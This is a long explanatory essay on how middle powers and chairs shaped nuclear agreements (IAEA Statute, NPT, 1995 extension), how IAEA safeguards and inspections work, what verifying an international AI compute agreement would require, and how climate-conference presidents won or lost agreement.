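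India's chief delegate, the physicist Homi Bhabha, objected that a country which accepted help at the start of its programme would never be free of inspectors, since safeguards would apply to each new generation of material made from the first. He also wanted to exempt natural uranium, because inspecting it would favour countries with their own deposits. India planned to use natural uranium in its CIRUS reactor, where it later produced the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test.

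Bhabha most strongly opposed a clause on plutonium, which reactors produce as they burn uranium. Under the draft, the agency could decide how a state used this plutonium and could require the state to deposit with the agency any amount the agency did not allow it to keep. Bhabha said this would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna" dominate any country that accepted assistance.

The United States, Britain and Canada had defeated most of India's objections in Washington, where India secured only a phrase limiting safeguards to those "relevant to the project or arrangement". Safeguards took up about half the debates in New York. Bhabha proposed that the agency should help only countries without military nuclear programmes. American and Indian delegates negotiated directly throughout the conference, but the Americans conceded little.

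Goldschmidt gives the fullest account of what happened next. On 19 October, the day of the planned vote, the Soviet Union backed India. Goldschmidt feared either deadlock or a narrow American victory, so he and August Lindt, the Swiss observer at the UN, tabled an amendment. It let a state keep the fissile material it needed for research and for reactors it had or was building. The United States asked for 48 hours. Dulles and Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, considered the text, and discussions lasted through Sunday 21 October. Canada argued for acceptance, while Britain tended to resist. All three eventually agreed. India also agreed that night and dropped its proposal about military programmes in recognition of the help it had received. The conference adopted the article the next day with one abstention.

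Goldschmidt was describing his own success. Fischer also credits the French and Swiss delegations but offers little independent confirmation, because his nearest note cites an unpublished British thesis that in turn cites an earlier article by Goldschmidt. Bechhoefer and Stein confirm what the compromise contained and agree that it removed the last obstacle to a unanimous conference. The best evidence of authorship may be Goldschmidt's statement that the main English-speaking powers thanked the French and Swiss in open session, since anyone could check that against the verbatim record. The two delegations very probably tabled the amendment, but it is less certain that they thought of it first, because the Americans and Indians held private talks for a month.

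France was not neutral. It had supported looser safeguards on natural uranium and resented American efforts to keep it from building the bomb, which gave India reason to trust a French proposal and Washington reason to suspect it. Canada's support may have mattered more. Canada had sided with the United States on strict safeguards, so its advice to Washington to give way would have been more credible, much as Kydd's model of biased mediators predicts. Canada was also supplying India with the CIRUS reactor and had its own reason to want a settlement.

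The Americans didn't give up much. They kept the accounting for natural uranium, and the plutonium that states retained would stay under safeguards. Bechhoefer and Stein thought that, with the technology of the time, the exception would cover very little plutonium, so most of it would still go to the agency. The two sides had failed to find this small concession in a month of direct talks, and a third party drafted it within hours of the vote, though Moravcsik might reasonably ask whether Washington would have offered something similar within a week anyway.

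### Thailand's clause and the choice of Vienna

Thailand proposed the clause in the IAEA Statute that lets a state ask the agency to apply safeguards to any of its own nuclear activities. Fischer describes the proposal as "obviously inspired by the USA", so Thailand may have contributed little more than its name. Some delegates thought the clause naive because they believed no government would volunteer for inspection, and a committee working late one night didn't bother to write a rule for recovering the cost of inspections. The clause, one of the most important in the Statute, later became a legal basis for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

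Vienna competed with Geneva, Copenhagen and Rio de Janeiro for the headquarters. Fischer attributes the choice of Vienna to Austria's neutrality and its position between the two blocs, which made the city acceptable to both Washington and Moscow. Delegates also expected the agency to store large amounts of fissile material, which favoured a neutral site. Goldschmidt says Bhabha's love of art and music was the deciding factor against Geneva. Austria had its own motive for hosting the agency. Heinz Haymerle, a senior Austrian diplomat, later said that hardly anyone had noticed when his country vanished from the map before the war, and that an international organisation in Vienna would make a second disappearance harder to miss.

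These explanations are compatible. Haymerle's shows why Austria asked, Fischer's shows why neither superpower objected, and Goldschmidt's concerns one influential delegate's taste. According to a research project described in the University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA*, the decision is under-examined, so ranking the explanations would be rash.

### Ireland's resolution and a committee with two chairs

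The Statute came into force in July 1957, but it didn't stop a state from building nuclear weapons without the agency's help. In 1958 Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, began pressing the General Assembly for a further agreement. The Soviet bloc abstained on his 1959 resolution and the United States on the 1960 version. On 4 December 1961 the Assembly adopted a third text unanimously. It called for a treaty under which nuclear states would not hand over control of their weapons or pass on the information needed to make them, and other states would not manufacture or acquire them.

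The word "control" made the text easier for Washington to accept, because American weapons could remain in allied countries as long as Americans controlled them. Ireland had supplied the outline of the treaty's first two articles almost seven years before governments signed it. This was intellectual leadership in Young's sense, and Ireland had no nuclear weapons, no uranium and no seat on the committee that negotiated the treaty.

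According to a State Department history, the United States and the Soviet Union created the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva by bilateral agreement in 1961, with five members from NATO, five from the Warsaw Pact and eight non-aligned countries. The eight were Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). The American and Soviet delegates were permanent co-chairs, so the two strongest parties held the chair's control over the draft.

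In 1965 the eight non-aligned members of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament drafted General Assembly resolution 2028, which called for an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The Egyptian delegate told the committee that the resolution formally required it to negotiate a treaty urgently.

The non-aligned members could complain about the delay, but only the United States could remove the main obstacle. It had considered a NATO nuclear fleet with multinational crews, the Multilateral Force, which Moscow feared would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons. According to a University of Maryland summary of the talks, American and Soviet officials looked for wording that would forbid transfers through an alliance as well as direct transfers. Washington gave up the fleet, and by the end of 1966 the two governments had largely agreed to ban transfers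 to any recipient.

### Two matching drafts and a blank article

On 24 August 1967 the American and Soviet delegations submitted separate but identical drafts to the committee. Both left Article III, on safeguards, blank. Time magazine reported that week that the two sides had agreed to resume the argument over inspection later. Euratom, the European atomic energy community, already had its own inspectors, and its Western European members didn't want the IAEA to displace them. The Soviet Union didn't want West Germany and its neighbours to inspect themselves.

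Another American document in the National Security Archive shows how the non-aligned members affected the timing. US officials hoped that circulating the identical drafts would head off pressure for an interim report from the committee. The document also shows that Soviet negotiators had proposed a compromise on the missing article and that Washington was consulting its NATO allies before replying. A file in the NonPro Archive, a collection of nuclear diplomacy records, describes a later exchange in which the Soviets accepted an American package after rewording its first sentence. The superpowers added the article in January 1968. It allowed states to sign safeguards agreements with the IAEA as a group, as the Euratom countries wanted.

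Mexico, Sweden and others worked on the rest of the treaty. The August drafts already had an article on peaceful nuclear energy. According to the NonPro Archive's *Page 96 from rg 0383 ud-wx-1343-q container 2* (2023), this article came from a new Soviet text that the Americans accepted, not from middle powers. Mexico proposed adding a duty for states to help others, where they could, to develop peaceful uses. It also asked for separate articles on the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions and on regional nuclear-free zones, having just helped to create one in Latin America. The co-chairs included versions of all three.

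Mexico's proposal on disarmament was less successful. The August drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico wanted the nuclear powers to negotiate "with all speed and perseverance" towards listed goals, such as ending nuclear tests and eliminating stockpiles. The January draft included a disarmament article but dropped the urgency and most of the list, and extended the duty to negotiate to every party. Sweden later secured three additions: the words "at an early date", a mention in the preamble of ending nuclear tests, and provision for review conferences every five years. Italy, a NATO member, had asked for the treaty to have a limited term, and the co-chairs set the first term at 25 years.

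The non-aligned members never had a veto. The State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* records that in 1967 the Soviet co-chair, Alexei Roshchin, admitted that the committee could not endorse a treaty without unanimity, but saw "no problem in finding procedural means" to send the text to the General Assembly anyway. The co-chairs sent it in March 1968. After another round of changes, mostly on peaceful use, the Assembly commended the treaty on 12 June by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Brazil and India were among those abstaining. Brazil did not join the treaty until 1998, and India never has.

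### The extension of 1995

Because of the 25-year term, the treaty's members had to decide in 1995, by simple majority, whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period or periods. The Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995) explains that they also chose to hold their regular five-yearly review at the same conference. Non-nuclear states could therefore raise the slow progress on disarmament when the nuclear powers needed their agreement to an extension.

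The nuclear powers wanted to make the treaty permanent, and Canada gathered more than a hundred sponsors, a clear majority, for a resolution to do so. Indonesia and several other non-aligned states preferred a series of 25-year terms. A vote would have settled the question legally, but it would have left a large minority resentful of a treaty that relies on their cooperation.

South Africa offered a way to avoid a divisive vote. It had dismantled its six nuclear weapons and joined the treaty in 1991, so it could speak with unusual authority. Its foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, supported extending the treaty indefinitely but asked for a stronger review process and principles members could use to judge progress. The United States had lobbied South Africa hard, and some non-aligned governments felt South Africa had deserted them.

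The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, took these ideas into private consultations with a smaller group of delegations and worked them into two documents, which he linked to the extension. The extension decision noted that a majority supported extension, so opponents could let it pass without voting for it. On 11 May the conference adopted all three without a vote, along with a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored to win over Arab states.

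Dhanapala brokered a decision that the losing side could accept, in place of a vote. He did not create the majority. The nuclear powers could have won the vote, and the treaty would probably have continued without him. Non-nuclear states gave up the chance to reconsider the treaty periodically and in return received promises without treaty force, including one to complete the test-ban treaty by 1996.

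### Whose bargain was it?

The case for the superpowers as brokers is strongest on the central prohibitions and the timing. Moscow joined the IAEA talks after changing its own policy, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty advanced when Washington gave up the NATO fleet. The two governments also chose the Geneva committee's members, shared its chair and bypassed it when it couldn't agree. Bechhoefer and Stein saw a common interest in 1957, writing that three nuclear-armed states were less dangerous than more than eighty. Roehrlich's archival research partly supports this. According to the Wilson Center's *The Cold War, the developing world, and the creation of the IAEA*, she found that American and Soviet negotiators sometimes understood each other strikingly well.

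She also concludes that developing countries had considerable influence on the IAEA's founding, a first for a major international organisation. Their leverage came partly from superpower rivalry. *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency* points out that Moscow backed India and other developing countries against safeguards while it pursued political influence through the new agency. States that might build nuclear weapons also had leverage over the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it would be of little use if they refused to sign. On the day the 1967 treaty drafts appeared, President Lyndon Johnson promised the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that the treaty would respond to the needs of aligned and non-aligned nations alike. The drafts that the superpowers or their allies first put forward did not include the regional board seats, the plutonium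 compromise, the disarmament article or the five-yearly reviews.

It is harder to tell whether these additions brought in states that would otherwise have stayed out. Sweden, which had studied building its own bomb, ratified in 1970, but its security policy was also changing. In 1956 India got much of what it wanted, but it still rejected the 1968 treaty. West Germany and Japan, two of the states most able to build a weapon, delayed ratification until 1975 and 1976, largely because they worried about how inspections would affect their industries. The safeguards article probably mattered more to them than Mexico's or Sweden's amendments, and the superpowers had negotiated that article with each other and with NATO allies.

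The second reading therefore explains more about why the agreements exist, while the first explains more about what they contain. Most of the middle powers were also bargaining for themselves, and none persuaded an unwilling superpower to negotiate. They came closest to impartial brokering with the Franco-Swiss amendment and Dhanapala's presidency, but in both cases the superpowers already wanted an agreement.

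## Why do rival states accept the IAEA's inspectors, and what would AI inspection need?

The IAEA has no police and cannot punish a state that breaks its promises under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union still relied on its work during the Cold War. People who want an AI treaty often ask for an "IAEA for AI". Whether that makes sense depends on what the inspectors do and which countries they inspect.

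### From a declaration to the Security Council

A state first tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where. From the time it decides to build a facility, it also describes the facility's layout and how material will move through it. According to IAEA guidance, these declarations are the basis for everything the inspectors do later.

The agency then keeps something like a bank account for each part of a plant. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships out 180 kg, it should have 520 kg left. If a count finds only 517 kg, the missing 3 kg may be stuck in the pipes, a measurement error, or in a weapons laboratory. In a large plant, measurement errors alone can hide the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. If 8,000 kg passes through each year, an error of 1% is 80 kg.

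Inspectors therefore need seals and cameras as well as accounting. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and a camera records movements between visits, so inspectors don't have to measure everything again. When they visit, they compare the plant's records with its reports, count items, and weigh or sample some of them. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists tricks they have to watch for, including dummy fuel assemblies, falsified shipping records, and material borrowed from another plant for the inspection.

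How often IAEA inspectors visit depends on two estimates. The "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses during production. The "conversion time" is how long the state would need to turn that material into metal bomb parts if it had already built and tested everything else.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Traditional detection goal |
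|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Uranium with at least 20% uranium-235 | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

On these figures, a well-prepared state could turn stolen plutonium metal into bomb parts before the next monthly check. The quantities are also disputed. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and member states would have to share the cost. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving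 Timely Detection* argues for figures about one-eighth of the present ones. The choice of threshold therefore depends partly on how much inspection governments will pay for, as well as on physics.

If the evidence suggests that a state has broken its agreement, the director general takes the matter to the Board of Governors. If the Board finds non-compliance, it "shall" report the state to the UN Security Council under the Statute. The Council can impose sanctions if nine of its fifteen members agree and none of the five permanent members uses its veto.

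### How the inspectors got into more places

The agency's first safeguards system, which the Board approved in 1961 over Soviet and Indian objections, covered only small reactors. In 1963 the Soviet Union began to support safeguards, and by 1968 the Board had extended the rules to large reactors and to plants that make or reprocess fuel. But the agency still inspected only the items that a state had placed under safeguards, often because a supplier insisted. A government could use its own technology to build a second reactor next door and keep inspectors out of it.

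The Non-Proliferation Treaty required non-nuclear states to put all their peaceful nuclear material under safeguards. A committee of about fifty governments negotiated the model safeguards agreement in Vienna in 1970–71, with Kurt Waldheim of Austria as its first chair. The agreement eased West German and Japanese worries about trade secrets by having inspectors track the flow of material and limiting routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" in a plant. This made the system acceptable to industrial countries, but it meant inspectors mostly saw what governments had chosen to show them.

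Iraq exploited this weakness. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council found that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a site the agency already visited, in buildings its inspectors did not enter. The agency's inspectors had checked the material Iraq declared and found almost all of it in order, but Iraq had not declared the enrichment programme.

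In 1993 the agency began a reform programme to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. It could do some of this under its existing powers, but the rest needed states' consent, so in 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol for states to sign. Accepting the protocol is voluntary, but a state that does so must declare much more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, sometimes at two hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. They can then judge whether a country as a whole has hidden anything, and they first made this judgement for Australia. The IAEA has counted 136 states with the protocol in force, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements.

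### Why the rivals agreed

The superpowers accepted the IAEA's inspectors largely because the inspectors would mainly work in other countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five recognised nuclear powers from compulsory safeguards. To reassure West Germany and Japan, President Johnson offered in 1967 to open American civilian nuclear plants to inspection, and Britain did the same. The Soviet Union and China followed in the 1980s. But the five states choose which plants to offer and can withdraw material for military use. The agency does not check how many bombs they have. When the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to verify limits on each other's missiles, they used their own satellites and later, under a 1987 treaty, their own inspectors.

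The two governments wanted to stop West Germany, Iran and dozens of other countries from building nuclear weapons. Neither would have trusted the other to inspect those countries, so an international staff was the least bad choice. Inspecting third countries is a much easier job for a neutral inspector than inspecting two superpowers that suspect each other.

Non-nuclear states needed their own reasons to trust the staff. The Statute forbids staff to take instructions from any government or to disclose industrial secrets, and a state can refuse a particular inspector. Members pay for most inspections through compulsory contributions, so the agency need not depend on whichever government is most interested in a case. The largest contributor, the United States, still has influence. It suspended its participation for several months in 1982–83 after a dispute over Israel's credentials. The IAEA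 says that safeguards funding has not kept pace with demand.

Since 1961 every director general has come from a country without nuclear weapons: Sigvard Eklund and Hans Blix from Sweden, Mohamed ElBaradei from Egypt, Yukiya Amano from Japan and Rafael Grossi from Argentina. Nationality doesn't guarantee impartiality, however. The Soviet Union opposed Eklund's appointment, and the United States tried to deny ElBaradei a third term. In a leaked 2009 cable, a US diplomat reported that Amano considered himself "solidly in the U.S. court" on key decisions. But after Donald Trump left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, Amano's agency kept reporting that Iran was complying with it, which did not help Washington. The inspectors' measurements and the Board's scrutiny gave a sympathetic director little room to slant the results.

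The Board has 35 members, including the United States, Russia and China. They see the director's reports and can challenge them, but none has a veto. This gives rivals a reason to stay in the system even when they dislike a finding.

### Iraq, 2002–03

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, again with special powers from the Security Council. ElBaradei's team investigated nuclear activities, while Blix, who had left the IAEA, led a separate UN body that looked for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The American government said Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

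On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Council that after 218 inspections at 141 sites his staff had found no evidence or plausible sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy, which American officials thought were for enriching uranium, were probably for rockets. Documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger were forged, and one carried the signature of a minister who had left office more than ten years before its date. Vice-President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong, and the invasion began on 20 March. The American-led team that later searched the country found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had not restarted it.

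ElBaradei had contradicted the United States, the agency's largest contributor, on a question of war, and he was right. His report made it easier for other governments to refuse to support the invasion, but it could not stop Washington, which had already decided to invade.

### Iran, 2025–26

The agency has had much less success in Iran, where it has struggled to get access. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that inspectors were due there on the morning of 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day and nobody from the agency has ever seen the plant. The United States joined the attack on 22 June.

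The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran complained that the agency had not condemned the strikes. Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo that September. Iran cancelled them on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution, according to the text of Grossi's latest report published by the Iranian site Tabnak as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). A second war began on 28 February 2026.

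In that report, dated 13 November 2026, Grossi wrote that the agency could not confirm that Iran had diverted no declared material, though it did not find that Iran had diverted any. His inspectors have lost track of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. If all of it is at 60%, it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (The Business Times) reports that they also cannot locate 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. When the Board met on 19 November, the agency had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

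Iran says its enemies used the inspectors' authority as cover for military strikes, and both attacks did follow findings by the agency. The timing doesn't show that the agency helped plan them, but another government might still hesitate to hand over a list of its most valuable sites. The United States made matters worse by offering 20 million dollars for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Grossi had to assure Iran that his inspectors would try to protect its secrets. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the agency has acknowledged that the attacks created an "unprecedented situation", and Grossi now asks only for gradual steps.

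The Board took fifteen months after its finding to refer Iran to the Security Council. It postponed the referral three times, as ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) recounts, and approved it on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia and China, which can both veto sanctions in the Security Council, voted against, as did Niger. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), Russia and China also joined Iran in a statement that the decision had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter.

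When the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, Russia and China voted in favour, and the Council later imposed sanctions. The procedure was the same in 2026, but the rivals disagreed about what to do with the agency's findings, and an impartial secretariat could not resolve that disagreement.

### Seismologists before diplomats

The test-ban treaty shows that technical work on verification can start before states agree on a treaty. In the 1970s the superpowers could not agree to ban underground nuclear tests, and they disagreed about, among other things, whether it was possible to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. In 1976, on Sweden's initiative, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which included seismologists from both blocs and was chaired by Swedes for the next twenty years. Its job was to design a way for countries to exchange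 and analyse seismic data, not to decide whether the result was good enough for a treaty or to negotiate one.

In its first report, in 1978, the group proposed a worldwide network of about fifty stations. It then ran trials in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995. The early work relied mainly on short summaries of each signal, because the Soviet Union was reluctant to share full recordings. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet Union agreed to share them, and the group redesigned the network to use full recordings. When governments began to negotiate the treaty in 1994, they had a tested system and people on every side who knew how it worked. The network now operates worldwide and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

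Sweden could not make the superpowers want a nuclear test ban, but it could make sure that once they did, they wouldn't need another ten years to work out how to verify it. Sweden also had good seismologists and its own recording stations to contribute, and any participant could repeat its analysis.

### What would a state declare about AI?

An AI agreement would have to begin with a list too. Governments could declare things that are measured in very different ways: specialised chips, the data centres that house them, the training runs that produce new models, and the results of safety tests.

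Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium for AI inspection. A frontier model needs thousands of them, they are expensive, and only a few companies can make the best ones. An agency could follow chips from the factory, count them in data centres, and look for hidden sites by their power consumption. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that believes superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, has built its proposals around tracking chips.

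*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example of the limits an AI agreement might set. It measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used, as developers do. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require states to report those above 10²² FLOP. It would also ban further training of an existing model beyond 10²³ FLOP. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building.

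A cluster of sixteen H100s, just small enough to escape declaration, performs about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at half its maximum speed. It would reach the reporting limit in about two weeks, the limit for further training in five months and the limit above which new models are banned in four years. Like the IAEA's conversion times, these figures estimate how long cheating would take. Linking small clusters together would shorten these times, so inspectors would have to look for secretly linked ones.

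Finding a chip doesn't reveal what it is doing, so Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would hand over a record of its declared training runs, and inspectors would pick chips at random and check whether their snapshots matched the record. If a developer had secretly used a tenth of its chips for something else, checking 44 chips would give a 99% chance of catching at least one of them, provided nobody had tampered with the snapshots.

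*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent kinds of check. Some use security features in the chips or separate devices attached to them, and others rely on people, such as whistleblower protections. Several layers would make cheating much harder than one, but the paper warns that some of the technology has not yet been built or properly tested. AI verification in 2025 was perhaps about as developed as seismic monitoring of nuclear tests was in 1976.

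Test results would be the hardest to verify. An inspector would need access to the model, the skill to get the best performance out of it, and a way to confirm that the company has supplied the real model. A few governments have AI security institutes that can do part of this, but they answer to their own ministers.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Nuclear accounting works because removing material leaves a shortfall that inspectors can detect. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a thief can copy it without changing the original, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Some powerful models are already public, including DeepSeek-R1, whose training used about four times as much computation as MIRI's proposed limit. An agency could monitor the chips that train and run models, but it could not recover copies that had already spread.

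AI has no equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity either. The nuclear figures are disputed, but 8 kg of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1970, while the danger of a given amount of training changes over time. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, work that took 10²⁵ FLOP would take 10²⁴ a little over two years later, and a limit that once prevented the training of a dangerous model would no longer do so.

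The AI agency would therefore have to keep changing its limits. The IAEA took forty years from its founding to adopt the Additional Protocol, and it moved fastest after its inspectors had missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. The draft treaty lets the AI agency's director general change limits immediately in an emergency, for thirty days, after which a council must approve the change. No IAEA director has had such power. Governments would be giving an official they do not control the right to halt work in their most valuable companies.

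Private ownership is a smaller obstacle than it looks, because the negotiators of 1970–71 found ways to limit what inspectors saw. But an AI inspector might need to examine training code and data, which are much easier to take than the equipment in a uranium plant. The two superpowers would also be asking for inspections that applied to themselves.

### MIRI's agreement and its objection to the analogy

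*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which MIRI published in November 2025, starts from this last difficulty. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing until someone knows how to advance it safely. The proposal has the same basic limits on new training runs and also restricts research that would make those limits useless. A technical body would coordinate the checks, but an Executive Council that begins with only the two superpowers would govern the agreement. Each could also use its own intelligence services to verify compliance.

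The book's draft treaty looks much more like the IAEA. Its executive council has fifteen members, five of them the permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected by region. Any eight members could vote to send inspectors to a suspected site, and nobody has a veto. This would give middle powers a good deal of influence, which is also a reason to doubt that Washington or Beijing would sign. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, already lets any member request a surprise inspection of another, including the United States, Russia and China, but no member has ever requested one.

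Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. They argue that the agreement can adapt faster if fewer governments have to approve each change. That is probably true, but this approach leaves other countries to join under rules written by two rivals, much as they did with the first two articles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) also argues that non-proliferation is the wrong comparison, because nuclear rules keep a dangerous technology away from new owners, while MIRI's agreement would stop everyone, including superpowers, from creating one. It instead compares the agreement to a wartime alliance between enemies, such as Britain and the Soviet Union's against Hitler. On this view, rivals will cooperate once they see superintelligence as a greater threat than each other.

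The objection to the nuclear comparison is sound, since the IAEA has never had to restrain the strongest states. The wartime alliance between Britain and the Soviet Union better explains why two rivals might want an agreement, but it offers little guidance on how they would check compliance. Britain could tell that the Soviet Union was fighting because the front line moved. A government that has promised not to train a model keeps its promise by doing nothing, which from outside looks much like training one in secret. MIRI also concedes that people may not find the AI threat clear or external, whereas in 1941 the British and Soviet governments needed no scientific panel to recognise the threat from the German army.

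Until the superpowers agree about the danger, a middle power could help develop ways to verify an AI agreement, roughly as Sweden did with seismology for nuclear testing. Shavit's snapshots and Baker's monitoring devices need trials on real chips, with one team trying to cheat and another trying to catch it. A government could run these trials in its own data centres and invite American and Chinese engineers to look for flaws in the results.

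## Why did some climate conference hosts get agreement and others fail?

Nearly 200 governments meet each year as the Conference of the Parties (COP) to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), adopted in 1992. The presidency usually changes each year while most of the parties, disputes and rules stay the same, so comparing the conferences is one of the better ways to find out how much a chair matters. The hosts were all middle powers, so status alone cannot explain why Mexico and France got agreements when Denmark and Türkiye did not.

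The president of a COP has the unusual power to judge whether an objection is serious enough to stop a decision. Governments never agreed on a voting rule, partly because oil exporters opposed majority votes, so the conference decides by consensus. No rule defines consensus exactly, so the president can declare a decision adopted even when a country objects.

### Kyoto, 1997

Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, an Argentine diplomat, used this power at Kyoto in December 1997. Japan hosted the conference and its environment minister presided, but Estrada chaired the committee that negotiated the Kyoto Protocol. The protocol set binding emission limits for industrial countries. Estrada had also chaired the preparatory talks for more than two years.

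On the last night, the committee went through the draft article by article, and two disputes could have prevented agreement. The United States wanted developing countries to be able to take on voluntary emission limits, which China and India opposed. Estrada heard both sides, announced that there was no consensus and removed the article. China and India also objected to a US proposal to let countries trade emission allowances. Estrada suspended the session, consulted, and came back with a few lines that allowed trading but left the rules to later conferences. Each side had lost one argument, and the committee approved the protocol that morning.

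In her 2005 book *The Organization of Global Negotiations*, Joanna Depledge, a former climate secretariat official, examines Estrada's methods and stresses the authority a chair builds up over time. Delegates put up with Estrada gavelling decisions through quickly because they had worked with him for years and believed he wanted an agreement. Two days before the conference was due to close, the American vice-president, Al Gore, also helped him by telling the US delegation to be more flexible.

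Estrada's authority as chair of the Kyoto talks did not extend to Washington. In July 1997 the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any protocol that limited American emissions unless it also set limits for developing countries. To keep China and India on board, Estrada removed an article on voluntary limits for developing countries. It was the closest the draft came to what the senators wanted, though it probably would not have satisfied them. President Clinton never sent the protocol to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

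### Copenhagen, 2009

Denmark was supposed to produce a successor to the Kyoto Protocol, but its government had two rival teams with different plans, according to *The Runaway Summit*, Per Meilstrup's 2010 account. The climate minister, Connie Hedegaard, and her officials had spent years building relationships with negotiators, including those from developing countries. Advisers to the prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, thought that only a small group of leaders could settle the main questions. Hedegaard's chief negotiator resigned weeks before the conference.

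On 8 December, the second day of the Copenhagen conference, the *Guardian* published a draft agreement that Denmark had shown to selected governments. Chairs often write compromise texts, as Amerasinghe's committee chairs had done in the law of the sea talks. But most delegations learned of Denmark's draft from a newspaper, and many developing countries thought it favoured the rich. Yvo de Boer, who headed the climate secretariat, wrote afterwards that the Danish paper had destroyed two years of work. For the rest of the conference, Denmark could hardly propose any text without reviving the suspicion that it had already made a deal with other countries.

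Hedegaard handed the presidency to Rasmussen on 16 December, as about 120 national leaders were arriving. His chairing showed that he did not know the UN's procedures well. On 18 December he gathered more than twenty leaders in a small room to work on a text. Barack Obama settled the last disputes in a separate meeting with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. He announced the deal to the press and flew home before most delegations had seen it.

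Rasmussen presented the Copenhagen Accord to the full conference in the early hours of 19 December and gave delegates an hour to consider it. Tuvalu, Venezuela, Bolivia, Sudan and a few others refused to accept it, objecting variously to its contents and to how the leaders had negotiated it. After hours of argument, a conference vice-president from the Bahamas took the chair and declared that the conference "takes note" of the accord, meaning it recorded the document without adopting it.

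The superpowers' agreement was therefore not enough to get the text adopted, but the accord still shaped what came later. It set a goal of keeping warming below 2°C, promised developing countries 100 billion dollars a year by 2020, and let each government write its own emissions pledge.

### Cancún, 2010

Mexico had a year to repair the damage. Its foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, and her chief negotiator, Luis Alfonso de Alba, held consultations that any government could attend, and repeatedly said there was no secret Mexican text. At Cancún, Espinosa paired ministers from developed countries with ministers from developing countries and asked them to look for compromises on particular issues. She also regularly called all the delegates together to update them on the smaller meetings.

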